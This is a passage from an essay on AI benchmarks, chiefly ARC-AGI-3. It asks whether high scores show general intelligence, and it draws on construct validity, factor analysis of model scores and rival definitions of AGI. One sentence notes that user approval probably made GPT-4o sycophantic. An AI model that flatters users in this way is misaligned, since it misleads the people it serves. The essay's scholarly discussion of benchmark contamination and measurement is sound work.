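A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the solutions that pass. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of what the private test contains. ARC Prize believes that this kind of practice helped models on the first two versions of the test, whether or not their developers intended it.

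ARC Prize's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt included neither the test's name nor the colour each number stands for. Gemini 3's reasoning nonetheless identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the mapping ARC-AGI uses. This strongly suggests that its training data included ARC-AGI puzzles. It is weaker evidence that the model was deliberately trained on large numbers of them, because it could have learned the colours from public web pages about the test.

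For ARC-AGI-3 the evidence is less direct. A reader commenting on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge predicted that companies would saturate the test by building large collections of similar games, but gave no evidence that any had done so. Scores rose sharply a few months after ARC Prize released the public games, which suggests that some may have. The contest also showed that preparation can work. Its winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with a system designed for the competition. Tufa Labs had also led at the halfway stage, using what ARC Prize (2026) describes as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

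However, the private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so a model that had practised on the public games would still have to work out new rules. The July results also show that much of the improvement did not need new training. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings, and Schema raised it further, both without changing its weights. The model could therefore already learn most of the public games if the software let it remember and test its ideas. GPT-6 Astra's notes from the recorded runs also show it working out each game's rules as it played.

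Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol may have trained on similar games, and a model that had done so would still need to take notes. ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk that the semi-private games have leaked, because testing a company's model means sending that company the games. Kamradt said that ARC Prize always asks companies whether they have trained on ARC and how, but its report on GPT-6 Astra does not include an answer from OpenAI. The rise most likely comes from a mixture of better reasoning, better use of memory and perhaps some practice on similar games, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. Developers could answer much of this question by publishing which games and puzzles they used in training.

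### What the test's makers concluded

ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's results "a major milestone" and a sudden jump in what the leading models can do. It accepted that the model had matched and surpassed people by the test's measure of efficiency. ARC Prize also wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", or artificial general intelligence.

This is consistent with what ARC Prize had said from the start, that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It may look like a change of mind because ARC Prize had also written that AGI will have arrived when an artificial system matches the learning efficiency of humans, and when it published the human data in the spring, it called them the "receipt" proving that AGI did not yet exist. But its full definition requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 135 small games cover few of those skills.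 Lukas Donkers, one of the game designers, told Push to Talk when every model was still below 1% that he thought a low score was good evidence that AGI had not arrived, but that a high score would leave the question open.

Donkers was wrong about how long the test would last. He expected that beating it would take a completely new kind of AI system, not just more money and computation from a big company. Within months, general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%.

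ARC Prize is cautious because the games have a narrow format, each has a fixed goal, and their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player who works out the rules can plan a whole level with confidence. Someone starting a new job can't do this, because colleagues react unpredictably and no one tells them when a task is complete. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones.

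## What does a high score on such a test show?

ARC Prize refused to treat GPT-6 Astra's results as proof of general intelligence. This makes sense only if a test is distinct from the ability it is meant to measure. Some scientists have rejected that distinction and defined the ability as whatever the test measures. Psychologists now usually distinguish the two and look for evidence that test scores reflect the ability.

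### When the test defines the ability

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a scientific concept means nothing more than the operations that measure it, a view philosophers call *operationalism*. A carpenter measures a table with a ruler, while an astronomer has to use light to measure the distance to a star. For Bridgman, these two methods strictly defined two concepts, even though people use the word "length" for both.

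Operationalism ends some arguments, because two researchers who will never agree on what intelligence is can still agree on how many actions a model took to finish a game. Its drawback is that every test defines its own concept, so a score on one test implies nothing about any other. Even changing the harness, the software around the model, makes a new test, as with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits OpenAI's harness with the higher score, though the lower score depended on a harness too. A strict operationalist can't ask which score is closer to the truth, because the two procedures measure different things.

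Edwin Boring meant his slogan that intelligence is what the tests test only as a starting point, though it sounds equally strict. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, he expected later observations to extend the definition, and he wanted researchers to check how closely test scores matched other achievements. He also warned against reading too much into a score. Some competent US Army surgeons did badly on the Army's intelligence tests, and Boring thought this meant only that they had become competent relatively late. That explanation is a claim about something outside the test, which strict operationalism doesn't allow.

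The correlations that make a test informative about people may not hold for machines. A person with a high IQ score will probably do well at school, but a program with the same score may be unable to do anything except solve IQ-test problems. Chen points out that researchers have built programs specifically to solve such problems, and that a developer can train a system on each part of a test separately.

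### Evidence that a score means something more

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to justify a test of a property nobody can observe directly, such as a personality trait. They called such a property a *construct*. A test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the intended construct. No single result establishes this, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence.

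Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates two kinds of validity with mathematics tests. If two tests both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. This is *convergent validity*. The two sets of scores should also agree more closely with each other than with scores on a history quiz, which is *discriminant validity*. If every test agrees equally well with every other, the scores are no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

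*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several more kinds of validity. A test has *content validity* if its tasks cover every important part of the construct, *predictive validity* if its scores forecast later performance, and *ecological validity* if it is relevant to real situations.

To test the claim that ARC-AGI-3 measures the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks in general, a researcher could give twenty models an accounting program that none of them has used and record how quickly each one stops making mistakes. If the claim is right, the models with the highest ARC-AGI-3 scores should improve fastest, and those scores should predict the speed of improvement better than a test of general knowledge does. Content validity is harder to defend, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 leave out learning from a teacher, from unreliable information or over several months.

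Many AI benchmarks come with little evidence of this kind. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or margins of error to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

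The review's worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, although models do noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because some of the originals were in their training data. They consider the score weaker evidence for the broader claim that a model can reason logically.

ARC-AGI-3 meets several of the review's recommendations. It is based on a precise definition and has a human baseline, secret games and a published analysis of models' errors. These features support the claim that a high score shows skill at learning new games of this type. A claim about learning in general also needs evidence from outside the games.

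### One model, three ARC scores

The three versions of ARC-AGI allow a simple check of convergent validity, because all of them come from Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. ARC Prize gives these scores for five models from the autumn of 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
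| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Someone who knew only one of Muse Spark Open's scores would conclude either that it was good at learning new rules (89.0%) or that it could hardly learn at all (0.42%).

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. On the grid puzzles, a model gets credit for a right answer however it reached it, while the scoring for the games penalises extra actions heavily and gives early levels little weight. A model that finished only the first level of every six-level game, with 3.4 times the baseline number of actions, would score 0.42%, which is poor but doesn't mean it learned nothing.

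The way the tests are scored can't explain why Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score almost the same on both sets of puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. The games may require a further ability. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence", or reasoning about new problems, whereas players of the games also have to gather information and keep track of it over many moves.

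Practice is another possible explanation, since developers have had the public grid puzzles for years longer than the public games. Two models might score equally on the puzzles because both had practised them, and differ on the games because only one can cope without practice, or because only one developer had built practice games. The harness may matter too, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, but testing both models with the same harness on a new kind of game would help.

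The models' order is much more consistent across versions than their scores. ARC Prize's list has 19 entries from July to November 2026 with scores on all three versions. Their rankings on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 have a correlation of about 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. So the two tests have something in common, which might be the ability to learn new rules, but might also be whatever makes newer and more expensive models better at nearly everything.

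A specialised system can also do well on one version of the test. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry in the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. A high score from a contest entry is much weaker evidence of general ability than the same score from a model that its developer also sells for writing, coding and research.

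### Measuring breadth without intelligence

One response to these problems is to stop trying to measure intelligence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure how well a model performs across many tasks, without supposing that any single property explains the results. They separate three assumptions that people often make together. If f(t) is a model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, the assumptions lead to three ways of evaluating it:

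- *Generality* takes the average of f(t) over tasks drawn from an environment Q, which specifies how likely each task is.
- *Stability* combines the scores on a fixed set of tasks S, on the assumption that S will stay representative.
- *Realism* supposes that the model has an inner property I, such as intelligence, and that a function g_t turns this property into a score on each task. The evaluation is the average of g_t(I) over Q.

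Dhar and colleagues keep generality and reject the other two. Their evidence is that the models with the best ARC-AGI scores are not always the best on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, or on tests of question answering, information extraction and coding. They show this in charts but give no correlation coefficient in the main text. Votes are also a questionable measure of ability, because users' approval probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The comparison with practical tasks is more relevant, but it covers only three tests.

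Much of the argument relies on a thought experiment in which three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The generality engineer trains for average performance over all three sports and succeeds. The stability engineer assumes that handball and badminton are enough, and the robot fails at polo. The realism engineer looks for a single "athletic intelligence", which Dhar and colleagues say cannot capture the conflicting demands of the three sports.

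The comparison is unfair to the stability engineer, who fails because the list left out polo. The generality engineer also worked from a list, but had the right one. Somebody has to choose Q, and a different choice can change which model scores highest. The average has the same form as universal intelligence, with the probabilities in Q replacing the simplicity weights, and it has the same problem.

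The case against realism doesn't work as stated either, because the formula allows I to be a list of numbers of any fixed length. A list with one number for each sport would fit any robot's performance perfectly. Realism is a substantial claim only if it says that a few numbers can account for performance on many tasks, and we need data to find out whether they can.

Dhar and colleagues also use "generality" in two incompatible ways. They first define it as an average score, but then argue that an average is inadequate because a model that fails the easiest tasks can get the same average as one that fails the hardest. Their second measure, adapted from work by Hernández-Orallo and others, is 1/S, where S reflects how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty. Suppose tasks are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. Model A solves everything up to difficulty 2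 and nothing harder, so its average is 0.2. Model B solves everything, so its average is 1.0. By the published formula, S² is the cube of the highest difficulty solved, divided by 12. A's generality is therefore about 1.22, eleven times B's 0.11, even though A solves far fewer tasks. The second measure might be useful alongside a separate measure of ability, but it can't replace one.

Their mathematical argument for testing on many tasks also has a gap. With n tasks and m questions in each, they first show that the error in estimating a model's average is at most about 1/√m + 1/√n, ignoring constants. They then state a bound of about 1/√(nm), which doesn't follow. With 100 tasks and 100 questions in each, the first expression gives 0.2 and the second 0.01. Extra questions about the same tasks don't reduce the error that comes from which tasks the tester happened to pick. For example, a tester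 who asked a million questions about each of five sports would still be unsure how a robot would do at a sixth.

The practical advice is sound despite these faults. Testing on more tasks gives a better estimate of breadth if the tester picks them at random from the kind of work that matters, and an employer can use the result without a theory of intelligence. But Bean and colleagues found random selection in only 17% of benchmarks.

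### Does one factor explain the scores?

*Factor analysis* is the standard way to find out whether a few numbers can account for performance on many tests. In its simplest form, it supposes that

score of model j on test i = L_i × f_j + e_ij.

Here f_j is a single number for the model, called its factor score. L_i is the test's *loading*, which reflects how strongly scores on that test depend on the factor, and e_ij is the remainder. If three models score 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics and 30, 50 and 70 in coding, one number per model reproduces both sets of scores, so the factor explains 100% of the variation. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on mental tests.

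In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published an influential early study of 591 language models. Kearns reports that one factor explained about 66% of the variation in the models' scores. Later studies have found that one factor explains at least as much. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found this in widely used benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) found it in creative tasks.

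| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 reasoning and language tasks | 72% of the variation that the tasks share |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |

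The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different statistical methods. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variation, but its analysis supported keeping up to three factors. Still, the studies' agreement is good evidence that someone who knows a model's scores on several of these tests can make a good guess about its scores on the others.

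It is less clear what the factor represents. Krakauer notes that later models tend to be better at everything, which would produce a strong factor even if the underlying abilities were separate. Removing the trend over time reduced the factor's share from 90% to 77%, so the trend is only part of the explanation. Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as developers specialise, from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months. These last two figures come from only seven models each, so the decline is suggestive at best.

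Krakauer also concludes that abilities trade off against each other, because most of the correlations between tests turned negative after the general factor was removed. But when all the tests depend on the factor about equally, as they did here, removing it is much like subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores then add up to roughly zero, so higher scores on some tests have to be offset by lower scores on others. With five tests that vary equally, the average correlation would be −0.25 even if there were no trade-off, which is close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

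Kearns thinks the general factor is mostly a stand-in for a model's size (its number of weights). Larger models had higher factor scores, but size accounted for less than half of the differences in those scores. When Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial.

Kearns's main argument is that the dominant factor breaks up in a statistical model that includes size. That model also changed the scale of the scores, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. With the new scale but without size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation. Adding size barely changed these figures, so the choice of scale seems to have split the factor. This is a reason to be careful about calling the factor "general", but it isn't evidence that the factor is only size.

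*AGC-Bench* shows how easily a factor can get a misleading name. Its creativity factor remained after the researchers removed the influence of a test of letter-string analogies, so they concluded that the factor was not just reasoning ability. But one test measures reasoning imperfectly, so removing its influence would leave much of any general ability in place. Removing the influence of a broad set of tests unrelated to creativity would give better evidence of discriminant validity.

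### Why a factor across models may differ from one across people

A factor describes how the members of a group differ, not what happens inside any one of them. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern from the idea that a single mental capacity causes it. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern could arise without such a capacity if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them.

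Language models' scores on different tests can also rise together because of a growing training budget. Suppose a company doubles its budget every year and spends the money on more mathematics problems and more translated books. Each new model will be better at both mathematics and translation, but the two skills could still be quite separate inside each model, so that further training in mathematics would not improve translation.

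The groups also differ in how they came about. Psychologists can draw a sample from a human population that exists whether or not anyone tests it. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, often with particular benchmarks in mind, and train it on much of the same text as competing models. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests. Some collections of models also contain many near-copies. Ilić and Gignac cut theirs from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove models that were too similar.

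A strong factor across models therefore doesn't show that they have whatever produces the factor in people. Researchers could investigate the cause more directly by changing one thing at a time. If they trained a model only on mathematics and it also improved at law, medicine and unfamiliar games, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared capacity than a correlation across finished models.

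Most of these studies also used tests that a frozen model takes once, with no opportunity to improve. Krakauer writes that Ilić and Gignac themselves concluded that their factor fitted achievement better than intelligence. To look for a general ability to learn, researchers would need to measure how quickly many models improve at many unfamiliar tasks, and check whether the models that learn one task quickly also learn the others quickly.

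## Does learning and adapting amount to general intelligence?

A spam filter learns from data and adapts to new spam, but it isn't generally intelligent, because it only ever learns to filter spam. An argument that a system is generally intelligent because it learns and adapts therefore needs another premise, that the system can do, or learn to do, many different things. A system can have one of these abilities without much of the other. A newborn baby can eventually learn most of what people know but can do hardly any of it yet. A chatbot whose weights are fixed can already do many things, but unless it saves notes, it keeps nothing it learns once the conversation ends.

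*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by whether they are about learning or doing. It prefers definitions about learning because they come with a measure, the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks. A definition about doing, it argues, needs an ever-growing set of benchmarks. But the speed of adaptation is harder to measure than the paper suggests. A tester still has to choose the tasks and decide whether to measure speed in hours or examples. In the earlier card-game example, the system that had already played a thousand games came out ahead or behind depending on whether the tester counted those games.

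### What "general" might mean

"General intelligence" can mean breadth of competence or a single underlying capacity. Many writers on AGI also use it to mean similarity to an educated human adult.

A system could have one of these without the others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. A company could also put a hundred specialist programs behind one chat window, creating a system with broad abilities that have no common source.

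Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that even people don't have general intelligence. They say evolution fitted us for a limited set of tasks, and we overlook the ones we can't do well. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers now play far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have replied that the brain is general in the same way as a universal computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

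In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran argues that a universal computer can run any other computer's program, but usually much more slowly, and that a much slower system might well be much less intelligent. This is a good reason not to base claims about human generality on what a brain could do in unlimited time. No person or machine has unlimited intelligence, but people could still have general intelligence if generality is a matter of degree. They can do a broader range of things than a chess program, and one can ask whether a chatbot's range is about as broad as theirs.

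The answer depends heavily on how general intelligence is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychological tests, levels of capability and efficiency in learning, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, some of which is now out of date. For learning efficiency, the evidence included a contest entry that solved 24% of a private set of ARC puzzles, but the leading models have since passed 90% on puzzles of that kind.

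### The case that chatbots already qualify

The best-known argument that AI has general intelligence is by Chen and colleagues, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They look for both breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each area).

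Chen and colleagues also argue that a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every subject, working like a human brain or surpassing human beings, because we don't ask any of this of one another. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can still recognise clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

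Erika Johnson, in an account for the university, describes the three tiers of evidence they use:

- *Turing-test level* covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of typed conversations, more often than they did the actual people.
- *Expert level* covers gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
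- *Superhuman level* covers revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the leading models had reached the first two levels. They did not require models to reach the superhuman level, since few people reach it either.

The argument from this evidence to the conclusion is an *inference to the best explanation*. We judge a colleague's intelligence without looking inside her head. We hear her talk, see her solve problems, and conclude that she is intelligent because that best explains what we observe. No single test is conclusive, but many observations together support the conclusion. Chen and colleagues want people to judge machines in the same way.

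They apply the same comparison to several objections. In their view, chatbots can be intelligent despite stating falsehoods with confidence, since people have false memories and biases. They argue that intelligence doesn't require a body either, because the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Nor must chatbots set their own goals, they argue, because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it spoke only when consulted.

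The oracle might never learn anything, which shows that Chen and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on learning. They argue from what chatbots can do, and their case would be just as strong if the models' weights had not come from training. It therefore doesn't support the claim that chatbots are generally intelligent *because* they learn and adapt.

### The slow chess master

Chen and colleagues consider the objection that children learn a concept from a few examples while language models need enormous amounts of data. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in a year.

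The two players are equally good at chess, but the objection was about intelligence. Most people would guess that the one-year master learns faster in general, and would be ahead by next summer if both took up the board game Go tomorrow. The example shows that slow learning can lead to the same skill, which Chollet would accept, since his formula separates the skill a system reaches from the experience it needed. To conclude that efficiency doesn't matter to intelligence, one must also assume that intelligence is the same thing as skill, which is the point in dispute.

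People learn from far less data than models do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The sample efficiency black hole* that one definition of intelligence is sample efficiency, or how little data someone needs to become competent in a subject. He estimates that a person is exposed to about 200 million tokens of language. Deaf people who use only sign language and reading take in far less, and their intelligence is fully general. Patel also doubts that models have become much more efficient in training over the last few years. He thinks they have improved mainly because developers found more and better data or used computation to create it.

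Chen and colleagues could answer that employers care about what a system can already do when they start using it. That is a good answer for a job that resembles the training data. It is weaker for a new kind of work with only a few examples, where the system has to learn a skill its developers did not supply.

### Explaining behaviour without intelligence

An inference to the best explanation depends on how that explanation compares with its rivals. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people built language models and know that they work by predicting text, and that this mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without supposing any intelligence. He argues that we have no such alternative explanation for human behaviour. Vannacci would accept that a system is AGI only on evidence that its known mechanism could not fully explain what it did.

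No machine could ever provide this evidence, because its mechanism produces everything it does. People couldn't provide it either once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain, and that explanation would surely not prove that nobody had ever been intelligent. The principle of predicting text also explains less than Vannacci suggests. It doesn't tell us how a model finds a particular proof, just as natural selection doesn't tell us how a mathematician finds one. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, says in Johnson's account that researchers lack a detailed explanation of how the models' abilities emerged.

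The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a better version of the objection, also in a comment on Daily Nous. He first offers an enormous lookup table, like Block's machine, as a counterexample to any definition that mentions only what a system can do. He then compares judging intelligence to judging an apple in a grocery store, where a quick glance is enough to tell that it grew on a tree. If we learned that a nearby factory made convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, we can infer intelligence from another person's clever behaviour partly because we know that the person has a human brain. We know something quite different about a chatbot, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence.

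Maudlin is right that taking a system's origin into account isn't bias. But background knowledge only makes the inference harder, and better evidence can make up for that, just as a shopper who suspects an apple is fake can cut it open. Nobody could build the full lookup table, so for a real chatbot the serious rival explanation is that it has practised on the test questions or on many others like them. The way to check is to give it new problems. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays. But functionalists usually care about the roles of states inside the system as well as its answers, so they can reject the lookup table too.

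The evidence in February 2026 that chatbots could solve new problems was weak, because Olympiad questions and doctoral-level problems resemble a lot of published material. A month after the article appeared, the leading models scored under 1% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, many of which ordinary people had finished. These scores made it hard to argue then that chatbots could do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can. Scores near 100% that autumn removed this counterexample and made the inference stronger than when Chen and colleagues drew it.

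Those scores also count against the argument in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) that models succeed because people do most of the work for them, partly by supplying well-structured problems. The games came without rules or a stated goal, so the models had to find the structure themselves. But people had designed each game to have a neat solution, which much real work doesn't have.

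Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of another letter to *Nature*, that similar answers can come from different processes. In a study they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often agreed. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models were confident even when the input pointed out the uncertainty. Confidence without evidence is a fault in the answer as well as a difference in the process, so Chen and colleagues can't fully answer this example by replying that they never claimed models think like people. A test that scored confidence along with the rating would detect that fault from behaviour alone.

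The philosopher P. D. Magnus also objects to the question itself in *Turing cycles*. Magnus calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and thinks the answer to the *Nature* article's title question may be yes in one sense and no in another. Magnus adds that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind science-fiction robots. Chen and colleagues can accept much of this, since intelligence can have breadth and depth without being one thing. But comparing a chatbot with "human level" requires a way to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses, and they don't supply one.

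Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, points out that they define AGI by what humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to require the human ability to move and act. They could limit the definition to cognitive tasks, but someone would have to choose which tasks to include, and that choice would strongly influence whether learning and adapting count as general intelligence.

### Ten abilities and one score

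*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at using them. The details are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of factor analysis. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, which don't include movement or touch. They weighted each at 10% and adapted human tests to measure them. A total of 100% would mean AGI.

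| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, finding hidden rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
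| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These figures are out of date. The project's page, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so there is no published total for that autumn's models.

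GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, the ability closest to what Dearborn and Colvin meant by learning, which is to gain something from experience and keep it. Adaptation in the narrow sense is one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning. The task is to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, much like the card test that H.M. passed despite his amnesia. Memory storage and reasoning together make up a fifth of the total score, so learning and adapting are a small part of general intelligence by this definition. A system that was perfect at both abilities and could do nothing else would score 20%, while GPT-5 scored 57% without any lasting learning.

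That result depends on the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose to favour breadth. Speed counts as much as reasoning, although few people would value the two equally. Adding up the scores also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, so a perfect score in mathematics offsets a zero in memory.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this and proposes a family of averages. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, each as a percentage of full marks, then

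AGI_p = (average of sᵢ^p)^(1/p).

When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further.

GPT-5's scores are 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%. Their arithmetic mean is 57%, but their geometric mean is 0% because one score is zero. Raising only the memory storage score from 0% to 30% would increase the arithmetic mean to 60% and the geometric mean to 54%.

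Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, partly because he used an earlier version of the scores, which averages 58%, but mainly because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to allow for the limits of measurement. The result depends heavily on the size of that number. Scoring GPT-5's memory storage at 1% instead of 0%, a difference few memory tests could detect, would raise the geometric mean of the scores in the table to 39%.

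Because the strict averages fall to near zero so easily, Fourati takes the average height of the curve from p = −1 to p = 1. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. He thinks these figures are more realistic, partly because GPT-5 was then scoring between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is poor evidence, because percentages on two different tests have no common unit, and the designers of ARC-AGI-2 could have raised or lowered its scores by including easier or harder puzzles.

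His main argument is better. In people, as in machines, one weak part can limit the whole, and someone who can't remember yesterday will struggle in most jobs. H.M. needed his mother's care despite an above-average IQ. But suppose a more extreme patient had full marks for nine abilities and couldn't store new memories. The arithmetic mean would give this patient 90%, and Fourati's measure would give less than 40%. The lower figure may be a fair estimate of how well the patient could live alone, but it seems much too low as an estimate of intelligence in someone who could still follow a proof, judge an argument and solve an unfamiliar problem. The right average depends on whether we want to measure independence or thinking, and we can't decide that from the ten scores.

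### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would not be surprised that the averages disagree. They write that anyone can list types of task, weight them and compute a score, but someone else can always build an equally plausible model that gives a very different score. They understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. They see no natural way to turn this ability into a single number, because there is no natural way to count goals and environments.

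AI has been called a *strange intelligence*. A familiar intelligence has roughly the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A strange one may be superhuman at some things and worse than a child at others, and may combine an original insight with a blunder that few humans would make, even within one subject. People would look just as strange to another species, since we can't navigate by echolocation, work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, or do much at the bottom of the sea. It would be unfair for a dolphin to judge our intelligence by its own standards, just as it would be unfair for us to call a computer stupid because it can't function in a desert without power.

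If they are right, neither a silly mistake nor an excellent IQ score proves whether a chatbot has general intelligence. Both kinds of evidence work fairly well for people because human abilities tend to go together in known ways. A teacher who sees a pupil solve hard equations can assume that the pupil can count.

Their case against a single scale is too strong in one respect, because a ranking doesn't depend on the weights when one system does at least as well as another on everything. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. A single factor also accounts for most of the differences between models' benchmark scores, which suggests that one number is often enough to compare models. Neither fact helps much with comparing a model and a person, because each is usually better at something. Hendrycks and colleagues' score hides this problem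 because it stops at the level of an educated adult, and a model gets no extra credit for knowing far more than any adult could.

In practice, a profile of a system's strengths and weaknesses may be more useful than a single score. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing test* describes a proposal in *Science* to judge whether a system's profile suits a particular role. For example, a law firm could accept a research assistant that is very bad at music but reject one that makes up legal cases.

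### Who moved the standard?

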